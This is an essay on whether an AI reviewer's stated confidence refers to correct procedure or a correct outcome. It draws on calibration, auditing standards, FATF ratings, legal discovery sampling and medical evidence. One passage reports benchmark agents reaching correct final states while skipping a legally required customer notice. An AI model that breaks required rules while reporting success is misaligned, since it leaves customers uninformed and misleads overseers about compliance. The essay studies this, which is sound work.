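# How an AI reviewer should signal whether its confidence rests on procedure or on outcomes

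## What is the difference between correct steps and a right result?

Banks, hospitals and law firms make many of their decisions by procedure. Staff work through a written list before a customer gets an account, a patient gets a drug or a contract goes out for signature, and a final reviewer checks and approves the finished file before the decision takes effect. That reviewer may be a person or an AI system built on a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write from huge amounts of text. An AI reviewer can attach a number to its approval to show how confident it is, either that staff followed the procedure or that the decision is right.

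Suppose a bank is about to open an account for a small import company. The bank's procedure requires an employee to collect the company's registration papers, copy the owner's passport, search the sanctions lists for the owner's name and record where the money comes from. An AI reviewer reads the file and writes "approved, 98% confident". The compliance manager takes this to mean that the employee almost certainly carried out all four steps correctly. A colleague who decides how closely to watch new accounts takes it to mean that the company is almost certainly a genuine importer and not a front for laundering money. The reviewer's sentence could mean either. If the passport is a good forgery, the employee could have carried out all four steps correctly even though the company is a front.

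Procedural confidence is the stated probability that every required step was carried out correctly. Outcome confidence is the stated probability that the result is right, judged by a standard other than the steps. In the bank's case, that standard is what the company later does with the account, which the bank may learn in three years or never.

Both are probabilities, so in principle one can check both against what happened. Calibration means that stated confidence matches frequency, so claims made at 80% confidence should be true about 80% of the time. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) write this condition as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was not. The bank's reviewer has supplied c but left out Y. Calibration is also a fairly weak requirement. As Lin and colleagues point out,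 a reviewer that states the average success rate as its confidence for every file is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell a good file from a bad one.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and the score improves with both calibration and the ability to tell files apart. A claim made at 98% scores 0.0004 if it is true and 0.9604 if it is false, so a few confident mistakes outweigh many confident successes.

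### The four combinations

Steps can be correct or faulty, and the result can be right or wrong. The meaning of "98%" causes no trouble when a file has correct steps and an honest importer, or a skipped sanctions search and a money launderer. Split cases are those with correct steps and a wrong result, or faulty steps and a right one.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 120 test tasks for AI agents (language models that act through software tools) in regulated customer service, gives a clear example of faulty steps with a right result. Two agents file the same dispute over an unauthorised payment. The bank requires the customer to confirm the complaint in writing, so a US rule, Regulation E, obliges it to tell the customer about this requirement and give the address for the confirmation. One agent passes on this notice and the other leaves it out, but the dispute records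 are identical. The second agent's run is a corrupt success, meaning a run that ends in the correct final state although the agent broke a required rule on the way. Across 840 runs by seven models, 69.3% reached the correct final state, but only 13.8% did so while also meeting the process requirements. These rates come from agents doing the work under a strict grader, which fails a run for a single breach, so they apply to reviewers only by analogy.

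It is fair to object that a customer who never got the notice has not had the right result either, and I see no way for a reviewer to answer that objection alone.

The bank has to decide beforehand whether "the result" means only a filed dispute or also an informed customer. Until it does, confidence in the outcome has no clear meaning.

The opposite case, correct steps without the right result, occurs in work on agents that operate a web browser. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a program that gives each agent's run a process score and a separate yes or no on the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login wall because it has no password earns full process credit, even though the user gets nothing. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned, so a score of 0.9 is different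 from a procedural confidence of 90%, which means a nine in ten chance that no step was faulty.

Decision analysts draw a similar grid. Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column for statisticians, labels the cells "deserved win", "bad beat", "dumb luck" and "just deserts". It singles out dumb luck, a bad decision with a good outcome, as the dangerous one because people learn from the success to repeat the mistake. The skipped sanctions search on an honest importer is a similar case. But the column sorts decisions by their likely results, given what people knew at the time. That test is broader than whether someone followed the list, because an employee can follow every step of a bad list and still make a bad decision.

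### Four ways to be let down

Sometimes the procedural claim is false because a step was skipped or done badly. The employee may have ticked the box for the sanctions search without running it, or run it on a misspelt name. A reviewer can catch this if the file contains the search log, but a ticked box alone doesn't show whether or how the search was run.

The procedural claim can also be false if the employee honestly ticks every item on the wrong list. Suppose the employee used last year's form, and this year's rules also require the names of the company's other owners. Getting the list right is hard. Yu and colleagues extracted 55 obligations from regulatory texts and merged them into 53 "rule cards", each with the conditions under which the obligation applies. Three senior software engineers reviewed every mapping, but Yu and colleagues still warn that passing their benchmark does not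 establish legal compliance. Lists can also be too long. Rosset and colleagues found that language models drawing up scoring criteria frequently add requirements that were never in the task.

On some files, the procedural claim is true but the result is wrong. The inputs may be false or missing, as with the forged passport, which the employee copied exactly as the procedure requires. Even when all the inputs are genuine, the procedure may not guarantee the right result. The four steps catch only some launderers, so a company can launder money and still pass them all, with an owner on no list, papers in order and a plausible explanation of the money.

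False inputs and a weak procedure need different remedies, even though a better procedure would have exposed the forgery. If a passport is doubtful, someone can call the issuing office about that one file. Finding out how many launderers pass the four steps requires records of how many earlier accounts turned out, which rereading the file can't supply. A procedure is validated when such records show how often following it produces the intended result.

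Whether a step counts as correct depends on how the list words it. In the forgery case, "copy the passport" succeeded, but "establish the owner's identity" would have failed. Lin and colleagues face the same choice with agents. A step can count as successful when it meets its own local goal, which an observer can usually see. Under a stricter definition, it counts only if the task can still end well after it. Correct steps then can't end in a wrong result, but nobody can observe during the work whether a step was correct. A reviewer that uses the stricter definition is therefore making a claim about the outcome, even though it is worded as a claim about procedure.

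### From the steps to the result

The two kinds of confidence are connected by a standard rule of probability, in which the upright bar means "given that":

P(right) = P(right | steps correct) × P(steps correct) + P(right | steps faulty) × P(steps faulty)

In an invented example, the bank's reviewer approves 1,000 files and reports 98% confidence in each. The steps are actually correct in 98% of the files. The result is right in 90% of the files with correct steps and in 60% of those with a faulty step.

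| | Result right | Result wrong | Files |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steps correct | 882 | 98 | 980 |
| Steps faulty | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| All files | 894 | 106 | 1,000 |

The result is right in 89.4% of files. Of the 106 wrong ones, 98 have no faulty step, so a second reviewer looking for procedural errors would find nothing in those 98. Eliminating every faulty step would raise the share of right results only to 90%.

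Here, "98%" is perfectly calibrated as a statement about steps, with a Brier score of 0.0196. Scored against the results, it gets 0.102, slightly worse than the 0.095 a reviewer would get by writing 89.4% on every file. Even perfect knowledge of the steps would help little. A reviewer who knew exactly which 20 files were faulty, and wrote 60% on those and 90% on the rest, would still score 0.093, because almost all the wrong results are in the clean files, where inspecting the steps cannot identify them.

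The most important number is the 90%, which the file does not contain. If the bank had a validated procedure that gave the right result 99% of the time, the overall share of right results would be 98.2%, and the manager and the colleague could read "98%" in their different ways without much harm. If nobody knew the rate, the share of right results could be anywhere from 1.2% to 99.2%, even with the other figures fixed. In medicine, auditing and elsewhere, the rate varies a good deal and has to be measured.

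### Where a figure for the steps comes from

P(steps correct) is itself a compound, since a file has many steps and one fault is enough to spoil the claim. A tutorial by the research organisation Ought works through a small case. Ought's *Checking reasoning steps* takes a sum about a baker who makes eight dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and splits the solution into four lines. For each line a language model judged whether it was correct, and the tutorial's program read off the probability that the model gave to answering "Yes". The four probabilities multiply to

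0.76 × 0.57 × 0.51 × 0.83 = 0.18

The solution of 96 cookies, six each, is sound. One case cannot prove a probability wrong, but 18% is very low for four lines of school arithmetic, and it illustrates how moderate doubt about each step becomes heavy doubt about the whole. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that even with 99% on every step, the chance that all are correct drops below one half at 69 steps. To justify 98% for a list of 20 equally reliable, independent steps, a reviewer would need about 99.9% on each.

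Steps are independent if success on one does not change the chance of success on the others. Ought's calculation does not require independence. Ought prompted the model to judge each line "assuming that the previous steps are correct", so the four figures are conditional probabilities. If those figures are accurate, their product is the exact probability that every step is correct, however the steps depend on each other. Multiplying the stand-alone success rates of the steps would require independence.

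Lin and colleagues show with a coin how far this can go wrong. Let two steps both succeed when the same coin lands heads. Each succeeds half the time, the product is one quarter, and the true chance that both succeed is one half. Now let one step succeed on heads and the other on tails: the product is still one quarter and the true chance is zero. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ between their successes, the exact figure is

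P(both correct) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5, that gives 0.855 instead of 0.81.

Errors in real work probably bunch together. A tired employee makes several on one file, and a wrong name typed at the start spoils every later search. For language models, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% on steps that follow a correct step and 8.9% on steps that follow an error. Bunching makes the simple product too pessimistic about the chance that every step is correct, because the same number of errors in fewer files leaves more files clean. Lin and colleagues found this in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores with an exact label for every step, where the product was lower than the observed rate for all but the shortest runs.

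The difference can be large. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the tasks when given them one at a time. If successes were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7%. The researchers explain this partly by the tendency of a model that copes with the early tasks in a chain to cope with the later ones, and partly by their grading, which checks only the final answer and the earlier steps on which later ones depend. Errors in other steps don't count against a run, even if a compliance auditor would report them, so the 72.7% is closer to a measure of outcomes than of procedure.

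The simple product also assumes that accuracy stays constant from step to step and that there is no self-correction. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) lists both assumptions, and finds that language models' accuracy does not stay constant over long tasks and that they may correct their own mistakes. Self-correction affects the two kinds of confidence differently. An employee who notices a botched sanctions search and reruns it before approval has fixed the result, but the steps count as correct only if the procedure allows a rerun.

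### When there is no separate right result

All of this assumes that a result can be right or wrong independently of the steps. The philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures by whether this is true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry describes his three kinds. Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that guarantees it. For example, having the person who cuts a cake take the last slice ensures equal slices. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard but no guarantee. Rawls's example is a criminal trial, which should convict all of the guilty and none of the innocent but can reach the wrong verdict even when everyone follows the rules. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. When a coin toss decides which team starts a game, neither team has a prior claim to start, so the result is fair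 only because the toss was fair.

The bank's procedure is imperfect in this sense, as are most medical protocols, so procedural confidence and outcome confidence are separate quantities in these cases. Under a perfect procedure, correct steps guarantee a right result, though a right result may still come about by luck after a faulty step. Outcome confidence does not apply to a pure procedure. For example, a reviewer that checks a lottery for school places can say how likely it is that the draw followed the rules, but a separate probability that the right children won would be meaningless.

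People disagree about which kind they are dealing with. In *Crime Stories*, a 2004 article in the *Deakin Law Review*, Morss argues against Rawls that the criminal trial is a pure case because there is no standpoint outside the trial from which to assess the verdict, so the verdict is correct if the procedure was. Morss allows that journalists and the public may properly look for other kinds of truth about the event, which seems to me to undermine most of the argument.

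If a reporter can discover that somebody else committed the crime, then a verdict can be wrong about who did it, and a reviewer can be more or less confident that it is right. Morss's position is stronger for questions that the law creates, such as whether a document has the signatures it needs to take effect.

Correct steps matter for their own sake, even when there is an independent standard for judging the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites studies in which people often cared more about being treated fairly by an institution than about the outcome they got. A defendant who never got a hearing has a complaint even if the verdict was accurate, and high confidence in the outcome does not answer that complaint.

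A single file can also call for both outcome confidence and procedural confidence. Suppose a clinic draws lots among eligible patients for the last place in a drug trial. A reviewer can state outcome confidence about whether the winner has the disease, because that fact doesn't depend on the paperwork. For the draw itself, the reviewer can only state how likely it is that the clinic ran it properly.

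## How do auditors and lawyers word the two claims?

Accountants already sell the two claims as separate products. A funder that wants to know whether a charity followed its purchasing rules can commission an agreed-upon procedures report, in which an accountant carries out a fixed list of checks and reports the results. A lender that wants to know whether a company's accounts are sound needs an audit. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international rules for accountants, has separate standards for the two kinds of work, including rules on the words an accountant may use.

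### Findings without an opinion

IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) includes a sample report on a company's purchasing. The accountant lists the contracts that the company signed in one year and checks whether at least three contractors from an approved list bid for each contract worth more than $25,000. The accountant also compares the price in each contract with the amount the company paid. Of the 125 contracts, 37 are worth more than $25,000. The company got the required bids for 36 of them, but the other, worth $65,000, never went out to bid. In 26 cases the company paid an amount that differed from the contract price. Management blames an emergency for the missing bids and a rise in sales tax for the payment differences. The accountant reports both explanations as management's and does not judge them.

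Readers must judge from these facts whether the company got good value, or whether three bids are enough to prevent favouritism. The client acknowledges that the checks suit the purpose. The accountant must state in the report that they make no representation about whether the checks suit the purpose, that they express no opinion, and that they might have found other matters if they had done further checks. The report also contains no probability. The IAASB expects different accountants who do the same check to reach equivalent results, so there is little uncertainty about the findings to quantify.

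An accountant may usually write "compare", "trace" or "recalculate". The IAASB warns against "we certify" and "we have ensured", because they imply an opinion, and against "test" or "evaluate" unless the accountant explains what the work involved. It gives "review cost allocations to determine if they are reasonable" as an example of a bad check, because some readers would take "review" to mean that the accountant had given a limited form of assurance, and because people disagree about what is reasonable.

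Although the client is responsible for the list of checks, the accountant must refuse the job if they know of facts showing that the checks are wrong for the purpose. One of the IAASB's examples is a client who has chosen the checks to bias the reader. By the same rule, an AI reviewer that knew the bank's employee had used last year's form could not just report that every box on it was ticked.

The IAASB's list of possible subjects for assurance reports includes the process that generates lottery draws. A lottery is one of Rawls's pure procedures, so a report on its steps covers everything there is to assess.

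### An opinion with reasonable assurance

An audit ends in an opinion on the accounts themselves. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 200* requires the auditor to first obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, which is an error or omission that could reasonably be expected to influence readers' economic decisions. It defines reasonable assurance as "a high, but not absolute, level of assurance", without giving a percentage. Assurance can't be absolute because most audit evidence is persuasive, not conclusive.

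The standard does set out what the remaining doubt consists of. Audit risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on misstated accounts, depends on how likely the accounts were to be misstated before the audit and on how likely the auditor's checks are to miss a misstatement. In an invented example, 20 of 100 companies produce materially misstated accounts, and the checks miss one misstatement in ten. The auditors approve two bad sets of accounts. If they also approve all 80 good ones, the share of approvals that are wrong is

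2 / (80 + 2) = 2.4%

If 50 of the 100 companies had misstated their accounts, the same checks would miss five of them, and 5 of the 55 approvals, or 9.1%, would be wrong. So to be confident in the accounts, an auditor needs to know roughly how common misstatements are among the clients, as well as how good the checks are. The same applies to the bank's reviewer when a file looks clean.

An audit opinion also gives no assurance that the company will survive or that its managers are efficient. If a company collapses a year after a favourable opinion, the collapse does not by itself show that the opinion was wrong.

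### Accounts that follow the rules and still mislead

Auditors judge a company's accounts against a financial reporting framework, the set of rules for preparing them. The IAASB distinguishes compliance frameworks from fair presentation frameworks. Both require management to follow the rules, but under a fair presentation framework management may also need to disclose more than the rules require or, in extremely rare cases, depart from one of them so that the accounts give a fair picture.

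IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 700 (Revised)* prescribes different wording for the two claims. Under a fair presentation framework, an auditor giving a favourable opinion states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position, or that they give "a true and fair view". Under a compliance framework, the auditor states only that management prepared the accounts, in all material respects, in accordance with the framework. Both opinions carry reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence, so readers can't tell from the auditor's confidence how narrow the claim is.

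The auditor's duties also differ. Under a fair presentation framework, the auditor must consider whether the accounts fairly represent the underlying transactions. If the accounts follow every rule but do not represent the transactions fairly, the auditor discusses the matter with management and may have to modify the opinion. Under a compliance framework, the auditor does not have to look for this problem, but an auditor who concludes that the accounts are misleading must discuss this with management and decide whether and how to mention it in the report.

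A US criminal case tested how far the rules protect an auditor who knows more than the accounts reveal. Continental Vending Machine Corporation had lent about $3.5 million to an affiliate, which had lent roughly the same amount to Continental's president, Harold Roth. Roth had used the money to finance his stock market dealings and couldn't repay it. He and others put up securities as collateral, about 80% of them Continental's own shares and bonds. A footnote in the 1962 accounts reported that "marketable securities" secured the debt. It didn't mention Roth's borrowing or that most of the collateral would become worthless if Continental failed. Five days after the company mailed the accounts, the collateral was worth $395,000.

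The government prosecuted three of the auditors. Eight eminent accountants testified for them that the footnote was consistent with generally accepted accounting principles, apart from one error in setting off debts against each other. The defence wanted the trial judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if the accounts were unfair by those principles. The judge refused, and the jury convicted. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), Judge Friendly, writing for a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions. He wrote that evidence of compliance "may be highly persuasive, but it is not conclusive", and that the critical test was whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented the company's position.

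Several points limit the ruling. The experts could not point to a specific rule that permitted the omissions, and relied on the profession's general practice of leaving such matters to an auditor's honest judgment. The footnote was also not fully compliant, because of the set-off error. The prosecution had to prove that the auditors knew the accounts were false or misleading, so an auditor who was merely deceived is not guilty under *Simon*. Friendly reasoned that accounting principles cover the usual case, where an accountant has no reason to doubt that management is honest, but that following them is not enough once the accountant has reason to believe that insiders are looting the company.

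### Two sets of ratings for one country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, makes a similar distinction when it rates countries. Its technical compliance ratings cover 40 Recommendations and show whether a country has the required laws, institutions and powers. Its effectiveness ratings cover 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities investigate and prosecute money laundering. In its assessment methodology, FATF (2022) states that the effectiveness assessment "differs fundamentally" from the technical compliance assessment because it evaluates whether the laws and institutions are producing the expected results.

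A legislature can pass a good law that nobody enforces. The methodology lists reasons why a country may do better or worse in practice than its laws suggest, including the risks it faces, the make-up of its financial sector, corruption and the independence of its courts. A single combined rating would hide the difference between law and practice, so a government would not know whether it needed new laws or better use of existing ones.

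Kuwait's two sets of ratings differ sharply. *Kuwait's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (FATF, 2024) rates the country compliant or largely compliant with 29 of the 40 Recommendations. "Largely compliant" means there are only minor shortcomings, according to a guide by FinIntegrity. On effectiveness, Kuwait was rated moderate for seven of the 11 outcomes and low for the other four, with none receiving either of the top two grades, "high" and "substantial".

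FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in Kuwait* (2024) rates the country's law against terrorist financing largely compliant, but gives its record of investigating and prosecuting the crime the lowest grade. It describes few prosecutions, several of which ended in acquittal. Kuwait had also begun a database of its companies' real owners, due to be complete by the summer of 2023, but less than 5% of it was filled in when the assessors visited that November.

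The same report contains something close to the opposite case. FATF rated Kuwait's rules for freezing terrorist assets non-compliant, yet the authorities had informally frozen assets worth millions of euros without a legal basis. FATF still gave a low rating for the outcome. Such freezes are unenforceable, so the faulty procedure made the good result less secure.

Effectiveness ratings are assessors' judgments and don't measure how much laundering takes place. Nobody can count undetected laundering, so assessors look at investigations, convictions, confiscations and the quality of records. These are closer to results than the text of a law is, but some of them are steps in another procedure. Kuwait has accepted that results need separate work. The Times Kuwait reports that the country committed in February 2026 to making its system more effective, after progress on most of the evaluation's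 recommendations.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In the discovery stage of a US civil lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant information and documents. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, *Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, requires a signature on these papers and sets out in part (g) what the signature means. Signers vouch for a paper only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but they must first make "a reasonable inquiry".

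On that basis, the lawyer certifies different things for different documents. When a side must disclose information without a request, its lawyer certifies that the disclosure is complete and correct. When a side responds to a request, its lawyer certifies that the response is consistent with the rules, has a proper purpose and is not unreasonable. The official committee note, quoted by the court in *McFadden v. Meeker Housing Authority*, adds that the lawyer does not certify the truth of the client's factual answers. By signing, the lawyer certifies having made a reasonable effort to ensure that the client has handed over everything available that the request covers.

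A lawyer can honestly sign a discovery response even though important documents are missing from it. In large cases some certainly will be missing, because lawyers search millions of files by keyword and a relevant email may not contain any of the keywords. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), the plaintiffs asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois to make a drug company check for relevant documents after such a search. The company would take a random sample of the null set, the documents that the search or the reviewers had rejected, and count the relevant ones. The share of relevant documents in the null set is called elusion. The company objected to the expense but offered no evidence of it, and the court ordered the sample. The court held that discovery need not be perfect, but that sampling helps to validate the search and supports the lawyer's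 claim to have made a reasonable inquiry.

The plaintiffs had asked for 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. The usual formula, which assumes the least favourable case of a pile that is half relevant, gives the sample size:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 2,401

The number of rejected documents a party needs to read barely depends on how many there are, so a party with five million needs to read about as many as one with half a million.

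A patent dispute over portable fans shows what such a sample can reveal. The seller Deal Genius had produced 54 emails and rejected 590,706 documents. Its lawyers read a random 2,397 of the rejected ones and found two that were relevant. Favro, in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, an order he wrote as the court's special master for these disputes, calculated the elusion rate:

2 / 2,397 = 0.08%

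Although that rate is low, it means about 493 missed documents across the whole pile, nine times as many as Deal Genius had produced. The estimate is also very rough because the sample contained only two relevant documents, and its 95% interval runs from about 60 to about 1,780. Favro mentions that parties sometimes agree to stop searching if the rate is below a benchmark such as 2%, which here would have meant more than 11,800 missed documents. He warns that a low rate gives little reassurance when the pile is huge and relevant documents are rare. The other side then proposed one more search term, which turned up 28 documents, all relevant, and Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another term.

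By sampling the rejected documents, a lawyer can measure how well the procedure worked in the current case, which the bank's reviewer could not do. The lawyer can still read any documents the procedure missed, whereas the bank cannot yet know which of its new customers will turn out to be launderers. But the party that rejected the documents usually also judges the sample, so a lawyer who misunderstood what was relevant the first time will probably make the same mistake again.

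### Why courts rarely ask whether an arbitrator was right

In arbitration, two parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The loser can ask a court to set aside the decision, called an award, but the Federal Arbitration Act allows this on few grounds. Section 10 covers corruption, fraud, evident partiality, misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, and arbitrators who exceed their powers. Section 11 lets a court correct obvious miscalculations and similar slips. Neither section covers an ordinary mistake about the law or the facts.

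In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and its tenant, Mattel, arbitrated a dispute over who should pay to clean up a contaminated site. Their agreement required the court to overturn the award if the arbitrator's legal conclusions were wrong, a ground the Federal Arbitration Act does not list. The arbitrator first decided for Mattel. A district court found a legal error and sent the case back, and the arbitrator then decided for the landlord. The US Supreme Court held that the grounds in sections 10 and 11 are the only ones available under the Act and that parties cannot add to them by contract. The Court reasoned that full review of the merits would turn arbitration into a prelude to slower and more expensive litigation. It left open whether parties could get wider review by another route, such as state law.

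A court that confirms an award therefore says very little about whether the arbitrator decided correctly. Unlike a lottery, the dispute over who had to pay for the clean-up had a right answer, or at least one that a court could look for, but Congress and the Court preferred a quick and final decision to a second opinion. An organisation might reasonably make the same choice for an AI reviewer and ask it to check only the steps, even where it could also check the result.

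### Scope, standard and level

A reader can tell from each of these forms what the claim covers, what standard the signer applied and how strongly the signer stands behind it.

| Form | What it covers | Standard | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures report | The listed checks | The wording of each check | Facts found, no opinion |
| Audit opinion, fair presentation | The accounts as a whole | The framework and a fair picture | Reasonable assurance |
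| Audit opinion, compliance | The accounts as a whole | The framework | Reasonable assurance |
| FATF technical compliance | Laws, institutions and powers | 40 Recommendations | One of four grades |
| FATF effectiveness | Results in practice | 11 outcomes | One of four grades |
| Signature on a discovery response | The response and the inquiry behind it | Rule 26(g) | Best knowledge after a reasonable inquiry |
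| Sample of rejected documents | The rejected pile | Relevance to the case | An estimate with a margin of error |
| Court order confirming an award | Mainly the conduct of the arbitration | Sections 10 and 11 | Binding, with hardly any view on the merits |

The bank's "approved, 98% confident" has only the last of the three, but it includes a number, which most of these forms lack. Professional practice is therefore a good precedent for separating the two claims, but a poor one for putting a probability on each. It is also only an analogy, because these signers are people and institutions that answer for what they sign, as the auditors in *Simon* did.

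Separate wording helps only if readers notice it. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers think a report's author has promised and what the author agreed to do. IAASB expects such misreadings. It suggests that accountants consider restricting who may see an agreed-upon procedures report if outsiders are likely to misinterpret the findings. It also warns that when a company's auditor carries out the agreed checks, readers may assume that the auditor's usual independence applies to that job too. It requires every full audit report to state that reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. These precautions are evidence that IAASB worries about the gap, but they don't show how many readers misread the reports or whether the extra sentences help.

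Lawyers and judges sometimes read a promise of reasonable effort as a promise of completeness. McConnell (2019), writing on a blog for defence lawyers, complains that some plaintiffs' lawyers apply "complete and correct" to every discovery response, although the rule uses those words only for disclosures. In *City of Rockford*, a dispute about a response to document requests, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois also used the disclosure wording to describe the lawyer's signature. A busy compliance manager could make the same mistake with an AI reviewer's note.

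Sometimes the auditor is at fault rather than the reader. In *Simon*, the auditors' experts thought it inappropriate for the footnote to reveal what the affiliate had done with Continental's money. Friendly answered that an auditor's certificate must at least imply that, as far as the auditor knows, insiders have not looted the company, or have made good what they took. Otherwise the public's reliance on it would be "a snare and a delusion". Stating the certificate's scope more carefully would not have met that objection, because the auditors knew about the looting and left it out.

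## How far does following a procedure predict a right result?

In the bank's invented example, the result was right in 90% of files with correct steps and 60% of the others. The gap shows how much checking the steps tells a reviewer about the result. Medicine has real figures for some procedures because hospitals treat many similar patients and soon learn who recovered.

The usual vocabulary comes from the physician Avedis Donabedian's 1966 paper *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, which distinguishes structure (buildings, equipment, staff and training), process (what clinicians do for the patient) and outcome (what then happens to the patient's health). According to *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?*, a review of hospital care, Donabedian thought good structures should promote good processes, which should in turn lead to better outcomes. Evidence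 on surgical checklists and sepsis care shows that the link from process to outcome can be unreliable.

### Surgical checklists

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) describes the introduction of a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities around the world. The surgical team confirms, for example, the patient's identity, the planned operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

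Ontario later told all its hospitals to use such checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared about 109,000 operations in the three months before adoption with about 106,000 in the three months after, at 101 hospitals. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, so the checklists may have modestly reduced deaths, but by far less than the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues saw.

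Neither study had a control group of hospitals without the checklist. The eight hospitals also got training and close attention from researchers, which could have improved care even without the checklist. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but the surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an accompanying editorial that many teams had probably not really used it.

If Leape was right, the records understate what the checklist can do. Suppose operations go well 97% of the time when the team runs the checklist and 93% of the time when it doesn't. If teams really ran only a quarter of the checklists they ticked, the success rate for ticked checklists would be

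0.25 × 97% + 0.75 × 93% = 94%

The benefit shrinks from four percentage points to one. A reviewer that can see only ticks should use 94%, the rate for files with ticks. It could use 97% only with better evidence, such as a recording from the operating room.

### Sepsis protocols

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2001, a trial at one US hospital found that an intensive six-hour protocol cut deaths in hospital from 46.5% to 30.5%. Doctors monitored patients through a catheter in a large vein and gave fluids, drugs and blood to reach set targets. Many hospitals adopted the protocol. Three large trials then randomly assigned patients to the protocol or to whatever care their doctors thought best.

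| Trial | Where | Patients | Deaths counted after | Protocol | Usual care |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| ProCESS (2014) | United States | 1,341 | 60 days | 21.0% | 18.9% |
| ARISE (2014) | Mainly Australia and New Zealand | 1,600 | 90 days | 18.6% | 18.8% |
| ProMISe (2015) | England | 1,260 | 90 days | 29.5% | 29.2% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. A third group in ProCESS was treated under a simpler protocol, and 18.2% died. Usual care had probably improved since 2001, as doctors learned to give antibiotics and fluids early, so the full protocol had less to add.

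A reviewer certain that staff had followed the protocol on an ARISE patient could be about 81% confident that the patient would be alive after 90 days. It could be equally confident about a patient who got usual care. The 81% is roughly the survival rate for patients like these, and confirming that staff followed the protocol barely changes the estimate. Competent doctors also treated the usual-care patients, so the trials don't show that careless treatment would have worked as well.

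Since 2015, the US government's Medicare programme has required hospitals to report whether they follow a different list of sepsis treatments, known as SEP-1, and it later decided to tie payments to the results. Ford, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed the evidence that SEP-1 saves lives. They found 17 studies, none of which was a randomised trial or had a low risk of bias. Twelve compared patients whose care complied with SEP-1 to patients whose care did not, and five of those found a benefit in at least one group of patients. One of the five found it only in patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, and another only in patients without septic shock. Of five studies that compared deaths before and after hospitals introduced SEP-1, one found a benefit, but it had not adjusted for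 a trend already under way.

Ford and colleagues concluded that no moderate- or high-quality evidence linked SEP-1 to survival, and that Medicare should reconsider paying for compliance. The treatments may still help. The largest study to find a benefit covered 245,740 older patients, and the adjusted death rate was 5.7 percentage points lower when care complied with SEP-1. But a hospital's AI reviewer that is 98% sure a file complies has no sound figure for how much compliance should raise its confidence in the patient's survival.

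### Why the link can look weaker or stronger than it is

Sicker patients distort these comparisons. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* describes research in which patients whose care did not comply with SEP-1 tended to be older and to have more additional illnesses and more complicated symptoms. Such patients are more likely to die whether or not staff follow the procedure. Once the researchers accounted for these differences, compliance was no longer associated with lower mortality. This is an example of confounding, in which another factor affects both whether staff follow the procedure and how the case ends.

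Confounding can make compliance look more or less effective than it is. In one study reviewed by Ford and colleagues, 11% of patients with compliant care died, against 18.4% of the others. The odds of death were 45% lower with compliant care, but after adjustment they were only 26% lower and the difference was no longer statistically significant. In another study, 35.7% of patients with compliant care died, against 24.8% of the others, so the treatments looked dangerous. After adjustment, the odds of death were 28% lower with compliant care, though not significantly so. Perhaps staff were quickest to give the full treatment to patients who were obviously very ill. An AI reviewer that learned its rates from raw hospital records could badly misjudge the value of compliance, and might even conclude that it is harmful.

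SEP-1's all-or-nothing scoring probably also weakens the link between compliance and outcomes. A hospital may have to report as many as 141 tasks for a single patient, according to Pepper, Jaswal and Sun (2018), in *Evidence Underpinning the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' Severe Sepsis*. If staff did each of 141 independent tasks correctly 99.5% of the time, they would get all of them right for only about half their patients. Most of the "non-compliant" patients would have received excellent care with one slip, so there would be little reason to expect them to do worse. A reviewer's procedural confidence predicts outcomes better if it distinguishes serious errors, such as a missed antibiotic, from minor ones, such as a late form.

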